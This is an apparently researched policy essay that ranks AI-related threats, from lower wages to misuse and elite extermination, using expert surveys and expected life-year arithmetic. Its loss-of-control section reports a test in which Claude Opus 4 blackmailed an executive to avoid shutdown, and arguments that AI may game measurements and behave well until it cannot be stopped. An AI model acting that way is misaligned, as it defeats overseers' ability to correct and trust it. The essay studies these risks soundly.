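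In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

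Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The second phrase is narrower than the first, so his account leaves it unclear whether a drone may choose a single target by itself.

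In the remarks AsiaOne carries, Bessent mentioned no written commitment. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Without published definitions or inspections, other countries cannot tell whether either side is keeping it. The agreement would also do little to stop an elite whose members were the humans in charge.

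### How likely such killings are by 2050

Limited killings with AI weapons are much more likely than extermination. One or two new mass killings begin each year, and armed drones are spreading rapidly. On that basis, there may be a 30% chance (range 10% to 60%) that by 2050 a government commits a mass killing that meets the project's threshold of 1,000 deaths and in which autonomous weapons do most of the killing. Some of those governments would have killed the same people with ordinary soldiers, so the risk added by AI is smaller than this estimate.

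Each step in the five-step chain to extermination, introduced earlier, can now be given a figure. The first is the earlier 30% estimate that most adults will be unable to earn a living by 2050. The third is the estimate of motive, which could be wrong by a factor of ten. The other three are rough judgements.

| Step | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI and robots can do nearly all work and fighting. | 15% | 30% | 50% |
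| If so, a small elite controls them. | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| If so, the elite wants most other people dead. | 0.25% | 2.5% | 25% |
| If so, it gives the order. | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| If so, nobody manages to stop the killing. | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| **Whole chain** | **1 in 2.7 million** | **1 in 6,000** | **1 in 44** |

The best guess is about 0.02%. The extreme results occur only if all five figures are low or all five are high. If the figures vary independently, about nine in ten combinations give a result between 0.001% and 0.3%. They probably don't vary independently, so the top of that range may be too low.

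The least certain estimate is the probability that the elite would have a motive, which accounts for about two-thirds of the uncertainty. Raising that probability from 2.5% to 25% changes the overall best guess from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 600.

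## What experts rank highest, and how far to trust their numbers

Many of the probabilities given so far are rough judgements, so it helps to compare them with the views of large groups of experts. The broadest comparison of AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study that questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts could see each other's anonymous reasons.

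The study covered 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks, then assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones. These five risks had the highest average severity without new measures:

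| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capabilities:** AI has abilities, such as hacking or weapons design, that could cause mass harm. | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| **Competitive dynamics:** companies or states race to release AI and neglect safety. | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks:** people use AI to attack others. | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
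| **Power centralisation:** AI concentrates power and wealth in a few hands. | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| **False information:** AI misleads people by accident. | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The ratings are so close that the order within the top five means little. Some categories also overlap. For example, an AI that helps a terrorist design a virus could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon.

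The experts still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks with the new measures in place. Environmental harm, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks were each at 12%, while power centralisation and "inequality and unemployment" were each at 11%. Competitive dynamics fell to 7%. The researchers did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

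MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, defines 24 risks, and deliberate extermination by an elite is not among them. An expert who feared it could have counted it under weapons or power centralisation, but nobody can separate that concern from the rest of those ratings, so the study does not show how likely experts think it is.

### What counts as a catastrophe

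The study's main flaw for comparing lost wages with deaths is its definition of a catastrophe, which covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. In its published instructions, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. A financial crash that killed nobody could therefore get the same rating as a plague that killed millions.

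These thresholds are far apart. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so a million deaths are equivalent to about $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Suppose a plague that kills a million people and a wave of job losses that costs $100 billion are both 12% likely. They would get the same score, but the expected harm would be $1.2 trillion for the plague and $12 billion for the job losses.

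Economic harm can reach the $100 billion threshold quite easily. One expert on the panel pointed out that this would happen if a million software engineers earning $100,000 lost a year's pay, which could happen even in a future that was good for society overall. Apollo estimates that AI already costs US workers $28 billion a year, which would add up to more than $100 billion in less than four years. Anyone who added up losses in this way should have put the chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment far above 11%, so many of the experts probably had something worse in mind.

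Some comments suggest that experts also used the wrong threshold for catastrophic losses. In comments on both cyberattacks and scams, experts treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, but the researchers had raised the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test. That change left no severity level for losses between those two figures.

The definition may also understate the danger of concentrated control. It treats a permanent worldwide dictatorship as equal to a million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that 100 million might be a closer match. The ratings of 11% for inequality and 12% for weapons therefore do not show that the two threats are about equally bad.

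### Who answered, and how they chose their numbers

The researchers invited experts from a database, asked them to recommend colleagues, contacted others through professional networks and let people nominate themselves. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. People who worry about AI may be more likely to reply, which can change the result a great deal.

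Suppose 200 of 1,000 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 40% and the other 800 put it at 5%. The average across all 1,000 is 12%. If half of the more worried group reply to a survey but only an eighth of the others do, the survey gets 100 answers from each group, and its average is 22.5%.

The panels also differed from risk to risk, because experts rated only the subjects they said they knew. Only 34 had expertise in environmental harm, compared with 66 in inequality and unemployment, 80 in power centralisation, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and 120 in dangerous capabilities. People often specialise in a danger because it alarms them, so a difference in ratings between two risks may partly reflect who rated them.

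The researchers also asked every expert to choose the three risks that concerned them most, which avoids this problem. The most common answers were weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by about 27%, and power centralisation, chosen by 24%. The high ratings for these two risks therefore do not come only from specialists.

The study reports averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. If nine people say 5% and one says 90%, the average is 13.5%, though the typical answer is 5%. Dividing 100 points among five levels also encourages round numbers. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance may enter 0 or 1, and many people treat 5 as a small number. This may be why the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including AI that exposes users to offensive content, even with new measures.

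### What forecasting tournaments found

Forecasting tournaments produce much lower numbers, partly because their questions cover much larger disasters. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). One question was how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

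The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, put a similar question to a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers separately for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it equals or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

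| Median estimate of the chance that AI kills more than 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, so these figures should be far below those in the Delphi study. The 2026 panel's forecast of smaller disasters, AI-driven events that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, allows a closer comparison. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and, if one happens, a one in four chance that it happens by 2031. Together these imply a chance of about 16% by 2031.

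The Delphi experts gave 21% to weapons and cyberattacks alone, a year earlier and with a death threshold 20,000 times as high. Some of the difference is because they could also count intangible harms and losses spread over many separate events, but the comparison still suggests that their figures are too high.

The track records of superforecasters and specialists don't settle how far to trust their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

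The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and people who forecast well in the short run were not consistently more or less worried about long-term risk. These results therefore don't show that the specialists' higher estimates of risk are better. The failure to foresee AI's progress still matters, because the 2026 panel's estimates of risk by 2050 are five times higher if progress is rapid.

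Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. In surveys of the public, the median estimate of the risk that AI would destroy humanity fell from 5% to one in 15 million when researchers phrased the question differently.

### How much of the risk AI adds

After Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the Delphi results online, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every cause and not just AI. If they would hardly change, he suggested, AI may be associated with the risks only because people now use it for almost everything, and may not have increased them.

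The Delphi study cannot answer this, because its questions did not cover a world without AI. This gap matters for its rating of environmental harm. Data centres of every kind used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so AI is unlikely to devastate a continent's environment by 2030. Experts who gave a high rating may have blamed AI for part of a much larger problem, or may have expected more than $100 billion in damage.

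In the 2026 panel, the median expert attributed about 67% of the risk of a global catastrophe to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. However, some of those who gave AI a large share argued that it would be involved in nearly every route to catastrophe, which was Grilo's concern.

If progress is rapid, the experts' median estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15%. If progress is slow, the medians are 2% for the risk from AI and 30% for AI's share of the total risk, which implies a total of about 7%. Rapid progress therefore adds about eight percentage points to the total, the same as it adds to the risk from AI. This is a rough calculation, because medians do not combine exactly, but it suggests that the experts expect AI to create new dangers rather than only contribute to existing ones.

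### Misuse: biological weapons and cyberattacks

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's contribution more directly in a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted safeguards, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA.

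Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that standard until after 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 model already met it in April 2025. They estimate that AI without the safeguards adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk, which works out to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The toll could be far higher, because a pandemic can kill millions.

Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing the work. In a trial published in 2026, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 beginners laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The trial used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much stronger. AI might also help trained biologists more than it helps beginners.

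The evidence that AI helps hackers is stronger. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did 80–90% of the work, and a few attacks succeeded. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in June the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of the company's newer models.

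Reported US losses from cybercrime were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The same panel expects them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The difference of $24 billion a year is a better measure of the harm from faster progress than either total.

Cyberattacks have so far killed very few people, but after hackers disrupted blood tests at London hospitals in 2024, one hospital found that the delay had contributed to a patient's death. A ranking by deaths should still place biological attack well above cyberattack, unless hackers can shut down power or water for long periods. In a ranking by money lost, cyberattack would come first in most years.

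### Loss of control

Experts in the Delphi study put the chance of catastrophe from AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's at about 17% without new measures and 9% with them. They disagreed about whether this could happen at all. Some thought AI had already shown it could deceive people and that nobody knew how to prevent it from developing unwanted goals. Others replied that AI has no goals of its own and only reflects the human values in its training.

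In November 2026, Paul Christiano warned of a meaningful risk that AI would take over within six to twelve months, which is far more urgent than most forecasts. *What failure looks like* (2019) sets out his reasoning. Developers train AI by rewarding results they can measure, so a system may learn to produce good measurements instead of good results. It may also learn that gaining influence helps it score well, and behave well until people can no longer stop it.

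Researchers have produced related behaviour in tests. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models control of email at a fictional company. When Claude Opus 4 learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down, it tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers designed the situation to leave the model few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use.

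The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. It judged, before most of the year's advances, that AI systems could not yet escape human control but were getting better at the skills they would need to do so.

One reply to Christiano is that progress may be slower, which would leave more time to find solutions. Ege Erdil forecasts only about a 20% chance of an explosive advance before 2029. Some members of the 2026 panel also expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. These are reasons to doubt that a takeover will happen within a year, but weaker reasons to dismiss the danger. A 20% chance of such rapid progress is high, and AI that hides its aims might give no warning.

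*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people with opposing views. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Discussion moved neither group far towards the other.

Misuse and loss of control still rank above the extermination scenario on almost any of these forecasts. The 2026 panel put the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid, which is 60 and 300 times the best guess of 1 in 6,000 for extermination. The panel's figures also include wars and any killing by an elite, so only part of each reflects misuse and loss of control. But even if those two accounted for only a tenth of the lower figure, they would still be six times as likely as extermination.

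### Forecasts of unemployment and inequality

Most forecasters expect little change in employment over the next few years. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reports that a forecasting panel expects US unemployment of about 4.4% in mid-2027, and the most pessimistic quarter of the panel expects only about 4.7%. In early December 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expected employment to rise by 1% by 2027, then fall to 0.5% below its starting level by 2030 and 4% below it by 2035. They expected unemployment among new graduates to nearly double between 2025 and 2035, but median wages to grow.

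Much larger changes are possible if AI advances quickly. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, along with AI specialists, superforecasters and the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 14% chance to rapid progress by 2030, meaning AI that outperforms people at many tasks and robots that can do nearly all household and industrial work. They made these forecasts for that case:

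| United States, if AI progress is rapid | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of adults working or looking for work (62.6% in 2025) | 59.1% | 55% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | 75% | 80% |

AI would cause about half of the fall in the first row, or 10 million lost jobs. The richest tenth last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939. The full study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive.

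Not every economist expects such moderate effects. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030. Workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five people who do mental work are unemployed. The abstract gives no probability for this scenario. In July 2026 hundreds of economists called for immediate action on AI's economic effects (ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026).

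The 2026 panel gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. When no speed of progress was assumed, the median expert expected almost no change.

These forecasts cast doubt on the earlier estimate of a 30% chance that most adults will be unable to earn a living by 2050. Even if AI progress is rapid, economists see only about a 10% chance that fewer than 45.5% of adults will be working or looking for work by then. The economists may be too cautious, because forecasters have underestimated AI before and the survey ended before most of the advances of 2026. But if the chance of near-complete automation is 10% rather than 30%, the estimated chance of the extermination scenario falls from 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 18,000.

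## A worked ranking with numbers

This example measures every threat in life-years. A life-year is one year of one person's life, and lost income counts as a fraction of a life-year. All the inputs are illustrative. Some come from the estimates in earlier sections, and others are round numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so readers can replace any they disagree with.

### Lower wages compared with extermination

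Suppose there is a 30% chance that, by 2050, AI makes 100 million people worse off by 0.05 of a life-year each year for ten years.

30% × 100 million × 0.05 × 10 = 15 million expected life-years

A loss of 0.05 life-years is equivalent to a severe pay cut. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) divides the $10 million that US agencies assign to a life by the 40 years that a 40-year-old might have left, which gives $250,000 per life-year. At that rate, 0.05 life-years is worth $12,500, or about 22% of what the average American consumes in a year. This is close to the $12,000 a year that each US worker would lose if AI shifted as much income to owners as all causes combined have since 1980.

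The number of people affected is large but plausible. *GAGI* (2026), which proposes a measure of national income adjusted for inequality, cites a World Economic Forum projection that 92 million jobs will disappear by 2030 and 170 million new ones will appear. AI is only one of the causes, and many people who lose those jobs will find others that pay as much.

The extermination scenario needs four steps in this simplified version:

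1. There is a 50% chance that AI can replace most labour by 2050.
2. If so, there is a 10% chance that an unaccountable group gains control.
3. If so, there is a 1% chance that the group wants to kill most other people.
4. If so, there is a 30% chance that it succeeds.

50% × 10% × 1% × 30% = 0.015%

If the group kills 4 billion people, who would each have lived another 40 years, the loss is 160 billion life-years.

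0.015% × 160 billion = 24 million expected life-years

The probability is about 1 in 6,700, close to the earlier best guess of 1 in 6,000, although the individual steps differ. With these inputs, extermination ranks above lower wages.

Each step needs its own evidence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress that support for one part of a route to catastrophe does not automatically support the rest. Payroll data on young workers, for example, are relevant to the first step but not to what an elite would want. Sienicki and Sienicki also reject using one multiplication for every route to disaster, and they give no probability of extinction.

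### The break-even point

The third step, the motive, is the hardest to estimate. If the chance that the group wants to kill is 0.01% instead of 1%, the expected loss from extermination falls from 24 million life-years to 240,000, about a sixtieth of the loss from lower wages. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss rises to 240 million, which is 16 times the loss from lower wages. The two threats tie when the chance is about 0.6%:

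1% × (15 million ÷ 24 million) ≈ 0.6%

Britain's finance ministry, HM Treasury, calls such a figure a switching value and tells officials to calculate one for their preferred option. Its *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) describes a project with an initial cost of £2 million that stops being worthwhile if that cost exceeds £2.58 million. An official can ask builders whether a 29% overrun is likely. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) explains that US guidance recommends a similar "break-even" analysis when officials cannot put a monetary value on an important cost or benefit.

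Nobody can check the motive figure in the same way, because there has never been an unaccountable elite with an automated army. A chance of 0.6% means that about one in 160 such elites would want most other people dead. To be 95% sure that the true rate was lower, a researcher would need to observe about 480 of them and find that none wanted this.

Someone who calls the extermination scenario obviously negligible is therefore assuming that the chance of such a motive is far below the break-even point of 0.6%, while calling the scenario obviously worse than wage cuts assumes a chance well above that. Arithmetic alone cannot justify either assumption. The earlier review of possible motives gave an overall estimate of 2.5%, which could be wrong by a factor of ten, so the plausible range runs from 0.25% to 25% and includes the break-even point.

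*Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) describes ways to decide when nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe. One is to take a weighted average of the best and worst estimates, with more cautious decision-makers putting more weight on the worst. If the chance of the motive could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%, extermination ranks above lower wages for anyone who gives the pessimistic estimate more than about 6% of the weight. Nobody can measure the right weight either, but it reflects how cautious someone wants to be, which people can at least debate openly.

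Other inputs can change the order too:

- **A smaller pay cut.** If each person loses $3,600 a year, or 5% of a $72,000 salary, the expected loss from lower wages falls to about 4.3 million life-years. The threats then tie when the chance of the motive is about 0.2%.
- **Unemployment instead of a pay cut.** World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report* (2026) associates becoming unemployed with an average fall of 0.7 points in life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. For someone who started at 7, that is a tenth of their satisfaction. If it counts as 0.1 of a life-year, the expected loss from lower wages doubles to 30 million, and the tie moves to about 1.3%.
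- **Poorer victims.** HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) gives extra weight to money lost by people on low incomes. By its formula, a pound counts about 2.5 times as much for a group with half the national median income. If the same total loss fell on such people, it would come to about 37 million life-years, and the tie would move to about 1.5%.
- **Slower automation.** The economists' forecasts in the previous section suggested that the chance of near-complete automation by 2050 might be about 10%. Using 10% for the first step cuts the expected loss from extermination to 4.8 million life-years, below the original figure for wages.

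Changing the size of the pay cut shifts the break-even point by at most a factor of a few, while plausible estimates of the motive differ by a factor of 100 or more.

### All the threats in one table

| Threat | Likelihood by 2050 | Life-years lost if it happens | Expected life-years lost | Range of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower wages** | 30% | 50 million | 15 million | 5 million to 25 million |
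| **Austerity** | 10% | 11.5 million | 1.2 million | 60,000 to 2.2 million |
| **Concentration of control** | 5% | 200 million | 10 million | 1.2 million to 48 million |
| **Misuse or loss of control** | 0.5% | 32 billion | 160 million | 32 million to 1.6 billion |
| **Extermination scenario** | 0.015% | 160 billion | 24 million | 1.6 million to 480 million |

The range for lower wages comes from varying the likelihood between 10% and 50%. This row leaves out the worst case, in which most adults cannot earn a living. A 10% chance that a billion people lose $12,500 a year for ten years would add 50 million life-years to the expected loss, enough to rank lower wages above extermination.

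The austerity row uses the earlier estimates that AI adds ten percentage points of risk in each rich country, or 115,000 expected deaths in all. The table uses an assumed loss of ten life-years per death, because many of the people who die after cuts to health and social care are old. No expert survey cited here includes an estimate of how much AI adds to the risk of austerity, so this row is especially speculative. It also leaves out deaths in poorer countries from cuts in foreign aid.

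The concentration of control row assumes that 200 million people lose their political rights for 20 years and that each loses the equivalent of 0.05 life-years annually, the same as for the severe pay cut. Some people would consider living under a dictatorship far worse than losing $12,500 a year, while others would hardly notice a change of regime. If a permanent worldwide dictatorship were as bad as 100 million deaths, as Saeri and colleagues suggest it might be, even a 1% chance of it would mean an expected loss of 40 million life-years.

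The 2026 expert panel put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The row for misuse and loss of control uses half of the 1% estimate, because that estimate also covers other causes. At 40 life-years each, 800 million deaths would mean losing 32 billion life-years. The low end of the range uses a tenth of the 1% estimate, and the high end uses the full 5%.

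Misuse and loss of control rank above lower wages across both ranges. They also rank above extermination unless the chance of a motive to kill exceeds about 7%, at which point the expected loss from extermination would reach 160 million life-years. However, the 0.5% in this row is not a measured frequency either, because it depends on forecasts of events that have never happened.

Deaths by neglect have no separate row because they overlap with the first three threats. The earlier estimate of a 5% chance of a million such deaths would add about 2 million expected life-years, too little to change the order.

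All the figures cover only people alive now. Including future generations would raise the figures for misuse and loss of control the most, because an engineered disease or an uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, whereas in the extermination scenario an elite survives and can have descendants.

### Counting control only once

An unaccountable group gaining control appears in two rows. Its 5% likelihood in the concentration of control row comes from multiplying the probabilities of the first two steps towards extermination (50% × 10%). This is close to the earlier 7% estimate for an AI-enabled coup.

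To avoid counting the same harm twice, the concentration of control row includes only lost political rights, and the extermination row includes only deaths. Once a group has control, both harms occur in only 0.3% of cases, which is the chance that the group wants to kill most people and succeeds (1% × 30%).

Halving the control step, from 10% to 5%, reduces both losses:

| | Chance of control 10% | Chance of control 5% | Reduction |
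|---|---|---|---|
| Lost political rights | 10 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| Extermination | 24 million | 12 million | 12 million |
| **Total expected life-years** | **34 million** | **17 million** | **17 million** |

Halving the motive step would also cut the loss from extermination by 12 million life-years, but it would do nothing for people living under a dictatorship that never planned to kill them. Reducing the chance of unaccountable control is worthwhile even for someone who thinks extermination is almost impossible. If the chance of the motive is only 0.01%, halving the control step still saves about 5.1 million life-years, nearly all from the first row.

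### Ranking by likelihood and by expected harm

Lower wages are the most likely threat in the table, followed by austerity, concentration of control, misuse or loss of control, and extermination. This order helps a government decide which harms to prepare for routinely, since it should expect to deal with falling wages but will probably never face an attempted extermination.

Misuse or loss of control ranks first by expected harm, followed by extermination, lower wages, concentration of control and austerity. The two least likely threats rank highest because they would kill so many people. Lower wages would come second if the chance of a motive for extermination were below 0.6%.

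*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains how regulators who look first at probability can classify risks differently from those who look first at severity. If a regulator with limited staff ignored every threat with a likelihood below 1%, it would drop misuse, loss of control and extermination, which together account for almost 90% of the expected harm in the table. If it instead ignored every harm smaller than a billion life-years, it would drop the other three threats, including pay cuts, the most likely threat in the table.

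Some common summaries of risk also leave out rare disasters. A P90 value is the level that an outcome stays at or below nine times out of ten. If a threat has less than a 10% chance of happening, its P90 loss is zero, so extermination would have the same P90 loss as a minor threat with a 5% chance. HM Treasury warns that P90 values often fail to capture rare and extreme outcomes.

### Ranking by harm avoided per unit of effort

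The following list shows the life-years that an additional $10 billion might save. This ranking is the least certain of the three because it depends on how well untested policies would work as well as on the size of each threat.

1. **Misuse or loss of control: 1.6 million.** This assumes that $10 billion removes 1% of the risk. In the Delphi study, experts thought that practical measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 12%, a reduction of about 43%. If those measures cost $400 billion, each $10 billion would buy a reduction of roughly 1%.
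2. **Austerity: 400,000.** Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that England's health service gained a year of healthy life for about every £13,000 of extra spending. After inflation, $25,000 is a reasonable figure, and $10 billion spent on replacing lost health funding would then save 400,000 life-years.
3. **Concentration of control: 340,000.** This again assumes a 1% reduction in risk. It saves 100,000 life-years' worth of political rights and 240,000 life-years from extermination.
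4. **Lower wages: 40,000.** This is the effect of paying $10 billion to workers who have lost income, at $250,000 per life-year. It rises to about 100,000 if the workers have half the median income.
5. **Extermination scenario: 24,000.** This assumes that work aimed only at the motive removes 0.1% of the risk. It is hard to name a project that would change the wishes of an elite that does not yet exist.

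Extermination falls from second place by expected harm to last place here because its motive is hard to influence. The best way to reduce the danger of extermination is to prevent unaccountable control, and that benefit is counted in the third row. Austerity moves up from last place to second because governments already know how to prevent the deaths it causes. The order of austerity and concentration of control means little, since a small change in either assumption would reverse it.

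Misuse and loss of control rank first on the assumption that $10 billion would remove 1% of the risk. If it removed less than 0.25%, austerity would rank higher, and below 0.025%, wages would too. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how well particular measures would work. They note that the experts' estimates may have fallen most where the risk was highest to begin with, so those falls are weak evidence that the measures would be effective. Jones found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing catastrophic AI risk was justified in most of the cases he modelled. But he had to assume how effective the spending would be, and his assumptions ranged from none of the risk being removable to all of it. He found that the spending might not be worthwhile where the risk was low and the spending ineffective.

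The first few billion spent on AI safety may be unusually effective because the field is still small. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that current spending is close to zero per cent of world output and tiny even compared with the AI industry's research budget.

Large companies' statements about AI risks are a poor guide to where money is needed. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compared the risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge with the severity ratings from the Delphi study and found no clear relationship (correlation −0.16, range −0.54 to 0.28). A company may acknowledge a risk because customers or regulators ask about it, even if other risks would do far more harm.

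The $10 billion list also compares policies with different objectives, which HM Treasury tells officials not to do with summary measures such as benefit-cost ratios. Its figure for wages comes from a simple cash payment, its figure for austerity from studies of health spending, and its figures for the other threats from guesses about how far money would reduce a rare risk. A gap as wide as the one between 1.6 million and 40,000 is worth investigating, but the list cannot be used to rank options that are only a few times apart.

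## Deciding what to act on first

New money should go first to preventing AI misuse and loss of control over AI, which rank highest both by expected harm and by the harm that spending might prevent. Limits on who controls AI and armed robots should come next, because they cost little and will be much harder to pass once a small group has that control. Governments can prepare for falling wages by passing laws now that authorize payments only if jobs disappear. The extermination scenario needs monitoring but hardly any dedicated funding, since the best protection against it is to prevent unaccountable control.

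Some measures address one threat and others help with several. The second kind is safer when nobody knows which threat will grow.

| Measure | Lower wages | Austerity and neglect | Concentrated control and extermination | Misuse and loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic income support | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Stronger worker bargaining | Yes | Slightly | Slightly | No |
| Taxes or public stakes in AI | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
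| Independent audits | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Legal limits on automated force | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Checks on orders for synthetic DNA | No | No | No | Biological attack only |

### Income support that grows when jobs disappear

Most US states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. A state can add 13 or 20 weeks when unemployment passes a legal threshold, but the thresholds are so strict that this rarely happens, according to *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* by Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber. Congress has instead passed temporary extensions in each recession.

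An automatic system would extend unemployment benefits by formula. One version adds 26 weeks when a state's unemployment rate reaches 6.5%, 39 weeks at 7.5% and 52 weeks at 8.5%. A government could also act earlier, when the national rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the past year. In the Great Recession, the national rate did not pass 6.5% until October 2008, ten months after the recession began.

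Chodorow-Reich and his co-authors simulated 18 designs for automatic extensions over the years 2001 to 2015. The more generous ones cost about as much as the extensions Congress passed, so making extensions automatic would add little to long-run spending. Congress targeted its extensions slightly better, paying more of the money when jobs were scarcest. But a formula is more reliable than Congress, which let emergency benefits lapse seven times between 2002 and 2012 and let the maximum extension fall from 67 weeks to zero in January 2014.

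The main objection to longer benefits is that they weaken the incentive to find work. Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, warn that such safety nets could leave millions of workers idle. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cites studies finding that extended benefits did little to discourage job searches in the Great Recession and the pandemic. Anthropic has an interest in making AI's effects look manageable, but other researchers did those studies. Fraud is a more practical worry, because outdated state computer systems led to billions of dollars in improper payments during the pandemic. Those systems need replacing before the next wave of claims.

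Unemployment benefits are also an imperfect remedy for AI's effects on jobs. A graduate who never finds a first job usually cannot claim them. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who stop looking for work. If 600 of 1,000 adults have jobs and 26 are looking for one, the unemployment rate is 4.2%. If 35 of those workers then lose their jobs and stop looking, the rate rises only to 4.4%. A good formula would therefore also use the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs.

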